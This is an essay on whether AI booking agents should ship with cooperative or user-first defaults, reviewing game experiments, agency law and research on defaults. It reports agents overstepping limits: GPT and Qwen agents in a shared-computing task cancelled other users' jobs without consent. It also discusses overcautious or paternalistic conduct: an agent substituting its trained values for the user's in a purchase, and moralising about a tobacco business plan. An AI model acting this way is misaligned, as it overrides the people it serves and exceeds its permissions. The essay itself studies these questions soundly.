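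An agent deciding whether to depart from the best joint action weighs its own gain against the group's loss multiplied by λ, its degree of concern for others. If departing would hurt the group, a large enough λ makes cooperating the better choice. The proof assumes that all agents share the same λ and that each can recognise the best joint action. Both assumptions are demanding. For example, a booking agent may know its own user's week in detail but nothing about how urgently three strangers need to see a doctor.

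The arithmetic also poses a problem for Davidson and MacAskill, who want drives that trade off only slightly against helpfulness. At λ = 1, the clinic agent still places the extra hold. A weak drive changes a decision only when the user gives up little and other people gain a lot. If the spare slot were worth just 0.5 to its user, any λ above 0.2 would stop the agent from placing the hold. A default such as "one hold at a time" avoids this problem because the agent follows it without weighing anything until the user lifts it. But it also blocks a second hold for a patient to whom a spare slot is worth 4, unless she thinks to ask for one.

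Concern for others does not help in every kind of game. Huang and colleagues cite a 2010 proof by Caragiannis and colleagues that a similar form of altruism can do harm in some congestion games, where the best route depends on which routes other people take. Huang and colleagues reply that these games are not social dilemmas, because no action is always the cooperative one. But agents that pick roads or restaurant times may often be in such games, so a company would need to know which game its agents are playing before it set a default.

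### Two players and a hidden choice of effort

Huang and colleagues tested the theory on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and Grok 4.1 Fast. In 27,000 one-shot games, two copies of the same model each advised one side of a dilemma. In one example, two rival AI companies decide whether to enforce safeguards against fraud. The prompt listed the points for each combination of choices.

Some games were prisoner's dilemmas, and others were stag hunts, in which a player does best by cooperating if the other player does too. In the harder version of each, players also chose between high and low effort, and no contract could refer to that choice. Huang and colleagues told some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's total, and gave the rest no goal. Depending on the condition, the agents had no contract, negotiated one that nobody enforced, or negotiated one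 that a program enforced by fining players, moving points between them or overriding their choices.

The table shows the share of games in the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort that ended in the best joint outcome, averaged over the five models. Huang and colleagues call this share efficiency.

| Contract | Selfish instruction | No instruction | Prosocial instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
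| Negotiated but not enforced | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100.0% |
| Negotiated and enforced | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise the bottom row, where selfish and prosocial agents remained about 60 points apart despite enforcement. In the simpler version, without hidden effort, the gap fell to 16 points, too small to distinguish from chance. This fits the theory that selfish agents exploit whatever a contract cannot cover.

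The middle column matters more to a company choosing a default, because without a prosocial agent it would probably ship an ordinary one, not one told to care only about its own score. With a contract of either kind, ordinary agents came within 13 points of prosocial ones. They usually chose high effort even though the contract could not mention effort. The prompts' wording may have helped, because one published prompt told the agent to honour its commitment.

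Without a contract, the difference was 90 points. The four clinic agents have no contract, because they never meet to negotiate. The game results therefore strongly support a cooperative instruction where agents have no chance to agree on terms, and support it less where they do. The stag hunt results follow the same pattern, with uninstructed agents at 28% without a contract, 94% with an unenforced one and 82% with an enforced one.

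Huang and colleagues also estimated each model's λ from its uninstructed play in the simpler games without contracts. The estimate for GPT-4o, the oldest of the five, was about 4 or higher. It was 0.11 for GPT-5.4, with a margin of error that includes zero, and 0.00 for the other three. A negative value would have fitted GPT-5.4 Mini's play even better, as if it were playing to beat the other side.

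These estimates seem inconsistent with Davidson and MacAskill's impression that models, especially OpenAI's, have more prosocial drives than the companies' documents imply. They also differ from the results of Huynh and colleagues, whose models mostly paid into a shared pool even when nobody benefited. The prompts may explain some of these differences, because Huang and colleagues listed the payoffs partly to steer the models towards rational play. If such details determine whether models cooperate, a company that wants cooperation has good reason to specify it in writing.

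### Five fishers and one lake

In a further 900 simulations, five agents fished a lake for up to twelve months. The lake held at most 100 tons of fish, and fishing ended if the stock fell below 5 tons. In half the runs, the remaining fish doubled each month, and in the other half the growth rate varied. With steady doubling, the agents could each catch 10 tons a month, for a total of 600 tons over the year, and the lake would still refill every month.

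On average, groups of five prosocial agents caught about 120 tons more than groups of five selfish ones and kept fishing about four months longer. Unenforced contracts added only about 30 tons. With steady growth, enforced contracts reduced the catch by about 28 tons, because agents set the limits too low and seldom raised them. One group of GPT-4o agents, for example, allowed each fisher 1.5 tons a month until the stock recovered to 75 tons. When an enforced contract was demonstrably wasteful, the agents renegotiated it in only 12% of rounds. A platform that ships a cap also risks setting it too low, which would leave slots empty while patients wait, and the cap might then go unchanged.

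The prosocial instruction was extreme because it directed each agent to care only about the group's total catch, and so to give its own fisher no more weight than anyone else. Few customers would want a booking agent like that. Huang and colleagues did not test intermediate weights, so their experiments don't show how mild a cooperative default could be and still work.

### When every user has a separate agent

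These games leave out most of what an agent does in a real job, such as reading messages, checking a calendar and keeping track of time. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents on tasks of this kind in 77 scenarios where several users shared a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a group order or trip, or a clinic's calendar. It compared teams, in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other, with a single coordinator agent that served all the users.

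They tested up to five models per task. The table shows results for two of them, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The budget and software queue figures are percentages of the best achievable result, and the clinic figures are percentages of cases handled successfully.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, team | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
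| Software queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the group orders and trips, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

Selfishness explains little of the gap, so the gap is weaker evidence for cooperative defaults than it appears. In the computing task, many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four users to sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run, whereas Opus 5 never did. Yet runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so respecting other users' jobs partly conflicted with getting a good result for the group.

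The clinic task shows that restraint can cause failures. The calendar was full, so an agent could fit in an urgent patient only by moving a routine appointment. A case succeeded only if the agents did this and found the moved patient another time. In most cases where Opus 5's agents missed an urgent patient's deadline, they had booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Paliskara and colleagues then told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers, and finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 71% to 95%, well above the coordinator's rate. A default of never moving another patient's appointment would have prevented the agents from fitting in urgent patients.

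In the hardest version of the software task, Paliskara and colleagues tried something close to a cooperative default. Four agents each had a change to merge before a deadline, and there was time for only three. Every agent received a written charter with instructions to treat the four changes as one release, agree on an order early, put the most valuable work first, and give way if its own change could not be ready. Opus 5 teams improved from 65% to 81% of the best result, slightly above the coordinator, while Sonnet 5 teams improved only from 55% to 58%.

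Telling the agents the release manager's order of priority, without the charter, worked better. It brought Opus 5 to 97% and Sonnet 5 to 67%, though in only five runs each. An agent willing to give way still has to know who should go first, and Huang and colleagues assume in their proof that it does.

The group orders suggest a less demanding kind of cooperative default. Agents often paid before they had read the other users' messages. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases with checkout blocked until the agent had read those messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran the cases unchanged. They built the block into the shared ordering tool, so the agent could not bypass it. But a company could ship "read the group's messages before paying" as an ordinary default, and few users would have reason to turn it off.

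### What remains when some users opt out

Users can switch a cooperative default off, so some agents in any large group will not cooperate, but most of the favourable evidence comes from groups in which every agent did. Huang and colleagues' proof that each party gains from prosocial play compares every agent cooperating with every agent defecting (0 and −1 in the clinic example). It does not cover a patient whose agent holds back while the others do not. In their two-player games, both sides always had the same kind of instruction. The jump from 9.2% to 99.5% therefore shows that one line in a prompt can decide the outcome when the user says nothing about the other side, which is what a default needs to do, but not what happens when only one side has that line.

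The fishing runs mixed the two types, with zero to five prosocial agents, but the gain of 120 tons is the difference between runs with none and runs with five. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single defecting agent can cause the lake to collapse, and that a lone defector does better than the agents it exploits. They suggest that agents could inspect each other's code or require some certificate of cooperativeness before they start to cooperate, but a default that users can change without telling anyone provides no such assurance.

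The benefit of a default that only some users keep depends on the resource. At the clinic, each extra hold does the same damage regardless of how many others there are. If three users keep the cap and one lifts it, the group's total is −1, compared with −4 if everyone places extra holds. Three quarters of the benefit remains, though the user who opted out gains 2 while the others lose. At the lake, a single agent can eliminate the benefit. If four agents take 10 tons each from a full lake and the fifth takes 60, no fish are left to reproduce.

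## The case for agents that follow only their user's wishes

People who favour user-first agents consider the person who delegates before they consider shared resources such as a lake or a clinic. They argue that an agent should be on its user's side, that a company should not decide what is good for society, and that users can balance their own interests against other people's if asked. None of these arguments depends on the others.

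### The duty of loyalty

A person who hires someone to sell her house or manage her savings can't watch every decision. She can't settle them all in advance either, because nobody can foresee every situation, and writing instructions for all the foreseeable ones would usually cost too much (Sitkoff 2013, *The Fiduciary Obligations of Financial Advisors Under the Law of Agency*). The law therefore gives the agent discretion and lets the client challenge its use afterwards. An agent who favoured someone else may have to compensate the client for the loss or hand over the profit. According to Cheong, Hua and colleagues in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, such duties let people trust lawyers and estate agents with limited supervision.

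The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) is the leading summary of American agency law. Section 8.01 requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with their relationship, and the next four sections apply that duty to common temptations. The right-hand column gives rough equivalents for software that books appointments.

| Section | Duty of a human agent | Rough equivalent for a booking agent |
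|---|---|---|
| 8.01 | Act loyally for the principal's benefit | Look for the appointment that suits its user best |
| 8.02 | Take no material benefit from a third party | Earn no secret fee from a clinic for filling its slots |
| 8.03 | Do not deal with the principal as, or for, the other side | Do not represent the clinic in the same booking |
| 8.04 | Do not compete with the principal or help competitors | Do not pass a good slot to a rival patient |
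| 8.05 | Do not use the principal's property or secrets for anyone else's purposes | Do not share the user's diary to help other patients plan |

These rules protect the principal from an agent's generosity to others as well as from its greed. Sitkoff cites the Restatement's commentary that an agent may not use its position to benefit a third party, which includes another client. Suppose a human assistant knows her employer would want a second clinic slot but leaves it free out of sympathy for strangers. She has probably breached her duty, even though she gained nothing.

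But a loyal agent doesn't have to take everything it can get for its principal. Section 8.09 confines agents to their actual authority, which depends on what they reasonably believe the principal wishes. A patient who asked for "an appointment" may not have wanted two. An agent is loyal if it holds only one slot for that reason, but its loyalty is divided if it does so because its supplier wants shorter queues.

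A lawyer's loyalty to a client has limits. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, a lawyer generally need not volunteer facts that would help the other side, but may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to them or help a client commit fraud. The Restatement's duty to follow instructions likewise covers only lawful ones. Under similar rules, a user-first booking agent could press for the earliest slot but could not invent an emergency to get it.

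### What a principal can consent to

Under section 8.06, a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise breach sections 8.01 to 8.05. The agent must seek that consent in good faith, disclose the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's decision, and deal fairly with the principal. The consent must cover a specific act, or a specified type of act that could be expected in the ordinary course of the work.

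Sitkoff gives the example of a financial adviser who sells a client his own securities. The client can approve such trades as a category rather than one by one, but the adviser must still be able to show that every trade was fair. The client can't authorise him to act in bad faith. A sweeping release from loyalty would also be invalid, because the client would have little chance to judge the risks when signing it.

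By this standard, the notice "your agent may consider other people's interests" is too vague to excuse a cooperative default. A notice such as "Your agent will hold one appointment at a time, even when a spare would help you" identifies the type of act and how it could disadvantage the user. It is less clear whether a patient who reads that notice and leaves the setting unchanged has consented, and rules written for human agents don't settle this question.

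The law of agency also contains a direct argument for a user-first default. Sitkoff explains that most fiduciary duties are defaults. They apply when the parties have not agreed otherwise, and in effect they require what the parties would have agreed if they had thought about the situation. Lawmakers, like a company shipping an agent, had to decide what the agent should do when the principal has said nothing, and they put the principal first. However, the imagined agreement is only between the principal and the agent, so the other patients in the queue have no say in it.

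### Who would owe loyalty when the agent is software

None of this binds software directly. A computer program can't be an agent in law, as Kleinberger (2011) notes in a textbook, and the Restatement's definition requires an agent to agree to act for the principal. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, add that a program can't face the financial or criminal penalties that a human agent can face for misbehaving.

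Legal scholars have responded by changing what the duty is used for or who owes it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet, and proposes that developers add loyalty to the values they train into models. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, places responsibility on the company that offers the system to a vulnerable user. Whether the duty arises depends on how the company designs and markets the system, how the system presents itself, and how much people actually rely on it. Under that approach, a company that advertises an assistant as "on your side" would struggle to deny the duty. *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, recommends a duty of loyalty for developers and deployers of consumer agents, particularly in fields such as finance and health care.

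Most of this work is about companies that steer users for profit. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems*, for example, describes a shopping agent that resists hidden kickbacks. Riedl and Desai come closest to addressing the different case of a company that gains nothing from shorter clinic queues.

In Riedl and Desai's example, a user asks an agent to buy a phonograph for less than $500. Two sellers offer identical products, and the agent buys from the more expensive one because that seller has stated a commitment to ending animal cruelty, which matches the values in the agent's training. The user gets the phonograph within her budget and sees nothing wrong. Riedl and Desai still count this as a harm, because the developer has put its own idea of harmlessness ahead of the user's benefit. They conclude that developers should train agents to be loyal to the user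 except where that would break the law.

When only one clinic agent holds back, the case resembles that of the phonograph buyer, because the agent's user gives up 2 for strangers without having agreed to. The resemblance is weaker when all four agents hold back, because each patient then benefits from the others' restraint, whereas the phonograph buyer doesn't get the extra money back. An argument from loyalty is therefore much stronger against a company that supplies a small share of the agents at a clinic than against one that supplies nearly all of them.

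Enforcement is also difficult. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and legal action will work well on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, therefore focuses on "observable contractual loyalty", which an outsider can test without deciding whether the software owes anyone a fiduciary duty.

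### Keeping companies from judging what is good for society

People who doubt that software owes loyalty to anyone can still want user-first agents because they worry about who would control the alternative. OpenAI worries about "adjudicating morality" because of its reach. It expects AI to become a foundational technology, like basic internet infrastructure, and wants rules that limit intellectual freedom only where it believes they are necessary. Similarly, few people would want a telephone company to judge which calls benefit the public, even if its judgement were good.

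In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan. If it first asks the user to consider whether the business is ethical, OpenAI counts that as a violation of its rulebook.

OpenAI doesn't expect smarter models to remove the difficulty, because intelligence alone can't determine which ethical trade-offs to make. A model also seldom knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside the conversation. At the clinic, for instance, a receptionist may release every unconfirmed hold at the end of the day. A spare hold would then do little harm, and an agent that refused to place one would inconvenience its user with almost no benefit to anyone else.

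These are good reasons to stop a model from deciding for itself what is in the public interest. They are weaker reasons to oppose a published limit of one slot, which anyone can read, criticise and switch off. OpenAI prefers written rules to an instruction to be "helpful and safe", partly because people can debate a written rule. Its reasoning supports explicit defaults over the model's private judgement more clearly than it supports user-first defaults over cooperative ones.

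Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, trust the companies less. They use "platform" for businesses such as Amazon, Google and Meta, which stand between people and the products, services and content they want, and they think OpenAI and xAI aspire to the same position. Unlike a lawyer, who represents one side, a platform stands between the sides, sets the terms on which they can deal and takes a share. Kapoor and colleagues expect these companies' agents to work the same way, because the companies already have the users, the data and billions of dollars in AI investments to recover.

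Kapoor and colleagues predict that these "platform agents" will watch users more closely, narrow their choice of sellers, control more of their attention and police their conduct. The last prediction is the most relevant to cooperative defaults. Developers use alignment techniques to make agents behave well, but they warn that a company can use the same techniques to enforce its own rules before a user has acted, whether or not those rules are legitimate. A limit on clinic slots would be a benign rule, but once customers are used to agents that refuse some advantages for other people's sake, a company could add a rule that mostly serves its advertisers.

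Kapoor and colleagues instead want "agent advocates", which users control and which act only for them. An advocate might run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. They propose three remedies to make such agents possible.

The first is public access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns. A small firm could build an advocate on a large company's closed model, but that company could change its terms or strategy at any time.

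Another remedy is open standards for interoperability and safety. Agents would carry credentials that identify someone responsible for their actions, and common protocols would let agents from different suppliers communicate. Digital clearinghouses, similar to today's payment infrastructure, would guard transactions against fraud and collusion and monitor them for harm to outsiders.

They also want market regulation. Competition authorities could forbid platforms from blocking users' agents from their websites, and perhaps require them to give authorised agents direct access. Rules on data portability would let a user move to another supplier without starting again.

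The proposal gives users control of their agents, so each user decides whether the agent cooperates. A user could tell an advocate to take every slot or to leave the spare ones alone. Kapoor and colleagues concede that advocates don't address collective action problems, although they don't think advocates necessarily make them worse. They still call advocates a Pareto improvement over the path they expect, meaning that some people would gain and nobody would lose.

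Whether that claim is true depends on what the advocates replace. In the clinic example, it would be false if one company had given all four patients a capped agent and four advocates with no cap then replaced it, because each patient would fall from 0 to −1. But a profit-seeking company might never have included the cap, in which case the patients would lose nothing in this respect and might gain privacy.

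Kapoor and colleagues do leave room for cooperation outside the agent. Organising users against a platform usually takes more effort than people will spend, and advocates could do some of that work. They could also help four patients agree to keep to one slot each. Kapoor and colleagues' clearinghouses could then check that the agents had kept to the agreement.

### Asking users to choose

A company that doesn't want to decide for its users can require them to decide. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) explored this idea for self-driving cars in *The Ethical Knob*, where they imagined letting the passenger choose whom the car should protect when a crash is unavoidable. The knob runs from altruistic, which favours people outside the car, through impartial to egoistic, which favours those inside. The manufacturer has to offer the settings and make sure the car follows the passenger's choice.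 Critics have answered that one setting should be mandatory for everyone.

An adjustable agent would suit the clinic fairly well. On the egoistic setting, the agent takes a spare slot whenever that helps its user. On the impartial setting, it takes one only if the slot is worth more to its user than the other patients lose, so a patient whose shifts keep changing could still have a spare slot. But the agent would often have to guess how much the other patients lose.

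The best-known evidence on required choice comes from pensions. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), Carroll, Choi and colleagues studied an American employer that once required new staff to say whether they wanted to join its retirement savings plan. This raised initial enrolment by 28 percentage points compared with the usual procedure, under which staff stayed out unless they signed up. Three months after hiring, savings looked as they would have after thirty months under the usual procedure. Evidently, many of the people a default would have left out had not decided against saving.

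Carroll and colleagues also found that a required choice beats a default when people tend to procrastinate and their preferences differ widely, while poor understanding of the subject favours a default. A spare slot is worth much more to some clinic patients than to others, which favours a required choice, but few patients know how their holds affect the queue, which favours a default.

The pension result doesn't carry over easily, because a worker's savings decision mainly affects that worker. At the clinic, suppose each agent asks its user, "Should I place extra holds when they help you?" A patient who cares only about her own result should say yes. If all four patients say yes, each ends up at −1, so they reach the dilemma even though they all chose freely.

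The same patient would pick the limit if the question asked her to set one rule for all four agents, as in Davidson and MacAskill's imagined poll. A company can offer her that choice honestly only if it controls the other agents or has an agreement with their suppliers. It could also offer "one slot, as long as the others do the same", which would appeal to conditional cooperators, but the agent would then need a way to find out what the others were doing.

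Questions also take time. If an agent asked about thirty kinds of shared resource during set-up, at twenty seconds each, the user would spend ten minutes on situations that might never arise. The agent could instead ask only when a case comes up, but a scarce appointment may be gone before a user in a meeting looks at her phone. A single setting for everything would need just one question, but a person may want to be generous towards other patients and drive a hard bargain with an airline.

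According to Sitkoff, parties to a contract face a similar problem. They write terms for the contingencies that are important and likely enough to justify the effort, and the duty of loyalty covers the rest. A platform could likewise ask users about a few frequent and important conflicts, such as holding scarce appointments, and use a default for the others, so active choice would narrow the dispute over defaults without ending it.

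### When agents bargained for their own users

User-first agents don't always leave other people worse off. In an experiment by Zhu, Thain and colleagues (*Choose Your Agent*, 2026), 243 people bargained in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour, and the colours were worth different amounts to different players. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the game picked one at random for the trade. Players earned a bonus based on the value they gained.

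Each group played three games, with a different kind of AI help in each. An Advisor recommended a move, which the player could change. A Coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A Delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players decided on every turn whether to use the help. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the Delegate's prompt gave it the "sole directive" of securing the largest possible gain for its player.

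Zhu and colleagues compared the results with those of 72 earlier groups that had no AI and achieved 53.7% of the possible gain on average. The middle column of the table shows the estimated change from that level, and the last column shows the share of players who would choose each kind of help for another game. The remaining 21.4% of players wanted no help.

| Help available | Change in the group's gain, in percentage points of the maximum | Players who would choose it again |
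|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.6 | 44.0% |
| Coach | +2.6 | 15.2% |
| Delegate | +8.4 | 19.3% |

The gain with the Delegate is promising but uncertain. Its p-value rose from 0.033 to 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05, when Zhu and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons. They nevertheless call the increase significant in their abstract.

More surprisingly, players in the Delegate games who made all their own proposals gained 21.6% more than players in the groups without AI, and slightly more than the players who used the Delegate. This could mean that one person's agent also benefits people who have none, but these players had access to an agent and chose not to let it make proposals, so they may simply have been better bargainers. The 21.6% difference is also not statistically significant after correction (p = 0.16). Advisor games had about as many accepted AI-assisted trades,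 yet players there who made their own proposals did no better than the groups without AI. Zhu and colleagues take this to suggest that self-selection explains at least part of the result.

Even so, the experiment shows no sign that agents working for one player exploited the others, probably because they proposed trades that created more value for the two traders combined. People tended to propose small, even swaps of about 10 chips, while AI-assisted proposals involved about 12 or 13. When players could edit the Advisor's proposals, they changed 29% of them, and about half of those changes made the trade smaller.

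The players' preference for the Advisor supports the idea that people want the final say, and several gave control as their reason. The experiment also shows that keeping control has a drawback, though it may be smaller in other settings. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal and spent more than 10 of them waiting for the AI, which left Advisor users little time to think. Zhu and colleagues suggest letting an agent act unless its user objects within a set period, but they warn that delegation loses much of its benefit if people feel they have to check every action.

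An agent can hold an extra clinic slot without anyone's agreement, but it can trade chips only if another player accepts. Even a completely self-interested agent therefore has to offer something that player wants. The trade can still narrow the third player's options, but neither trader has to accept a loss.

### Four loyal agents at the clinic

In the example, four loyal agents that each place an extra hold produce the worst possible total without lying, breaking the law or disobeying an instruction. Each patient ends at −1 when she could have had 0, which is a poor result even if loyalty is judged by how well it serves the agent's own user.

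Defenders of user-first agents can answer that the clinic should make the rule. Riedl and Desai discuss bots that reserve restaurant tables and resell them, which raises prices for diners and can leave the restaurant with empty seats. They would train agents to disclose that they are AI and whom they represent. A restaurant could then turn away resellers and still accept an agent that books for a regular customer.

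Disclosure would help a clinic in the same way. An honest agent can't get around a limit of one hold per patient by booking in a relative's name, so an honest, user-first agent might respect the limit as reliably as a cooperative one. This works only if somebody runs the resource, notices the problem and sets a sensible limit. The clinic in the example has not set one, and some shared resources, such as a quiet back road that many navigation agents choose at once, may have nobody who could.

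A company that supplies all four agents serves four patients who want the same slots. Section 8.06 of the Restatement covers agents who act for several principals in a transaction between them. Such an agent must act in good faith towards each principal, tell each about the others and deal fairly with all. The rule doesn't strictly apply to patients in a queue, because they are not making a transaction with one another, but the company could adapt it to reconcile loyalty with restraint. It could tell all four patients that it proposes to hold one slot for each, explain what they would give up and gain, and ask for their consent. A patient has a selfish reason to agree if she expects the others to accept if she accepts and refuse if she refuses. If her refusal would not change their answers, she does better to refuse, because her agent can then take the spare slot and leave her at +2 while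 the other three fall to −1.

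## Whether users and models keep the settings they are given

Supporters of cooperative and user-first defaults would both let users change the setting, so their dispute matters only to the extent that users leave it alone. If every patient at the clinic decided for herself whether her agent should hold spare slots, the agents would place the same number of holds whichever default the company chose. Researchers call a default sticky if it tends to stay in place even though people can change it.

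A delegated agent's default, such as the one-slot cap, works only if the user leaves it on and the model follows it when a second slot comes up. Most of the evidence about users comes from people who filled in forms or played games for small sums of money. The evidence about models is newer, and there is much less of it.

### Why people leave a setting alone

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes three reasons earlier researchers had proposed for people keeping defaults. Changing a setting takes effort, and a person who finds the default acceptable may never examine the alternatives. People also take a default as advice, because they assume that whoever chose it thinks it suits them. They follow it less when they distrust that person or organization. Finally, people compare the alternatives with the default, which they feel they already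 have, so giving it up feels like a loss.

These causes would not all work equally well at the clinic. A patient can lift the cap by typing "hold two if you can", so effort would keep it in place mainly for people who don't know it exists. Implied advice suits a cooperative default poorly, because a patient who learns that the cap is meant to benefit other people has less reason to read it as advice about her own interests. Whether disclosure weakens defaults in practice is a separate question. The reference point depends on what the patient is used to: a second slot is a bonus if her agent has always held one, but the cap is a loss if it has always held two. A company that lets agents hold extra slots by default this year would probably find it harder to introduce the cap next year.

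Jachimowicz and colleagues had two coders rate how strongly the default in each published experiment relied on advice, a reference point, or the effort of switching. Defaults that worked as advice or as a reference point had larger effects, while effort made no detectable difference. But the effort of switching hardly varied across the experiments, and it varies a great deal across real institutions. For example, Chile once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement.

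### The average effect and its corrections

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 comparisons of opt-out and opt-in versions of a choice, with 73,675 participants in total. A company deciding whether to ship the cap on or off is choosing between the same two versions. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. In the 38 comparisons with a yes-or-no outcome, the share of people who ended up with the option was 27 percentage points higher when it was the default.

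That is a large effect, but it makes the benefit from repetition smaller than Davidson and MacAskill expect. If the default changes what happens in only 27% of bookings, a million bookings at the clinic save the group 270,000 instead of a million.

The effects also varied widely around the average. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 found a significant effect in the expected direction, ten found no significant effect, and two found that people chose the option less often when it was the default. Chance differences between samples account for only about 2% of the variation. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and smaller for environmental choices.

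Jachimowicz and colleagues also coded whether each choice mainly benefited the person making it or somebody else, and found no detectable influence on the size of the effect. This is mildly encouraging for cooperative defaults, but they tested it alongside many other characteristics with only 58 data points, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference. The weaker results for environmental choices suggest that such a difference may exist, since those choices often involve giving something up for a shared resource.

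Published averages can be too high because experiments that worked are easier to publish. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that their average was, if anything, too low. It rose to 0.80 when they filled in eight results that seemed to be missing. They warn that one of their tests is unreliable when results vary as much as these do.

Research on nudges in general has since come under heavier criticism. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves the options open, and a default is one kind. Mertens and colleagues (2022) averaged 447 published effects of nudges and got 0.43 standard deviations. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, corrected the same data for publication bias in three ways and got −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after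 adjusting for publication bias*, got 0.04.

Maier and colleagues also looked separately at nudges that change the structure of a choice, a group that includes defaults. The table compares their figures with two averages for defaults alone. The second average comes from *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, which covers only 14 results for defaults. The ranges are 95% intervals.

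| Analysis | What it averages | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues | Defaults | 0.68 (0.53 to 0.83) |
| *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* | Defaults | 0.58 (0.17 to 1.00) |
| Maier and colleagues, uncorrected | Structure nudges | 0.58 (0.50 to 0.66) |
| Maier and colleagues, corrected | Structure nudges | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) |
| Maier and colleagues, corrected, most precise result from each study | Structure nudges | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) |

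For a choice that divides people about evenly, effects of 0.12 and 0.23 would mean differences of roughly 5 and 10 percentage points, far below 27. Maier and colleagues consider the evidence for this group inconclusive. Szaszi and colleagues would still expect large and consistent effects from a few kinds of nudge, including defaults, but they cite Jachimowicz and colleagues for this, so their view is not independent support.

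Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes the corrections. About 91% of the published effects are positive; many are small and a few are large. The correcting models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so they imply that many negative results went unpublished. But the same pattern would appear if most nudges helped slightly and a few helped a lot. Among effects in the intended direction, the two main models still imply averages of 0.26 and 0.44. This is a fair criticism of headlines that called nudging useless, but it is less helpful to a company planning a default, which can't know beforehand whether its own will work.

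Time pressure may explain some of the spread. *The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments in which defaults had a clear advantage when people decided quickly and little or none when they took longer. Someone who has just installed an agent and wants an appointment is probably in a hurry, which would make them more likely to keep the cap on the first day.

### What happened to savings defaults over several years

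Pension plans are the best field case for studying a default over a longer period, because many American employers enrol new staff automatically and let them opt out. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) found that automatic enrolment had the familiar large effect on participation and contributions after 12 months, but had increased savings only modestly by 36 months. This pattern is consistent with workers behaving as if changing their contribution cost them about $250.

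Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine changes in employers' savings plans. According to Fortune (2024), they found that automatic enrolment raised net contributions by only 0.6% of income a year. A second default, which raises each worker's savings rate on a schedule, added 0.3%. Only 40% of workers under the second default saved more on the first scheduled date, and more opted out over time.

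Opting out explains only part of the shortfall. Choi and colleagues point out that workers often change jobs, sometimes before the employer's contributions fully belong to them, and withdraw a large share of their savings when they leave. A default can therefore gradually lose its effect even when people keep it. A clinic patient could likewise leave her agent's cap on and phone the receptionist for a second slot.

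People are also more likely to opt out of defaults that require more of them. In *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, Beshears, Guo and colleagues studied a plan that set aside 12% of income by default, much more than the plans in earlier research. After a year, three quarters of employees had opted out. Patients may likewise keep a cap much longer if it occasionally denies them a spare slot than if it visibly makes them lose an appointment.

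### Defaults in games about shared resources

Unlike a default that makes workers save more, which mainly helps the workers themselves, a cooperative default asks people to give something up for others. Some field evidence suggests that people accept this too. *From self-interest to collective action* (Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Berger and colleagues in which making carbon offsets the default for flight bookings led more customers to pay for them, even when they cost several hundred euros. It also cites Liebe and colleagues, who found that more people take green electricity when it is the default.

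Laboratory games show more directly how defaults affect behavior in social dilemmas. In a public-goods game, each player decides how much to pay into a pool that benefits everyone. Altmann and Falk (2009) and Cappelletti, Mittone and Ploner (2014) found that cooperative defaults raise contributions, particularly among players who score low on tests of reflective thinking, as summarized by Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*. Liu and Riyanto (2017) found weaker and less consistent effects in games where the group must reach a threshold.

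A default can affect what people choose even if hardly anyone accepts it. Fosgaard and Piovesan (2015), in *Nudge for (the Public) Good*, pre-filled players' screens with the contributions of either a free rider, who gives nothing, or a conditional cooperator, who matches what others give. The vast majority changed the numbers, but the strategies they entered still differed depending on which default they had seen.

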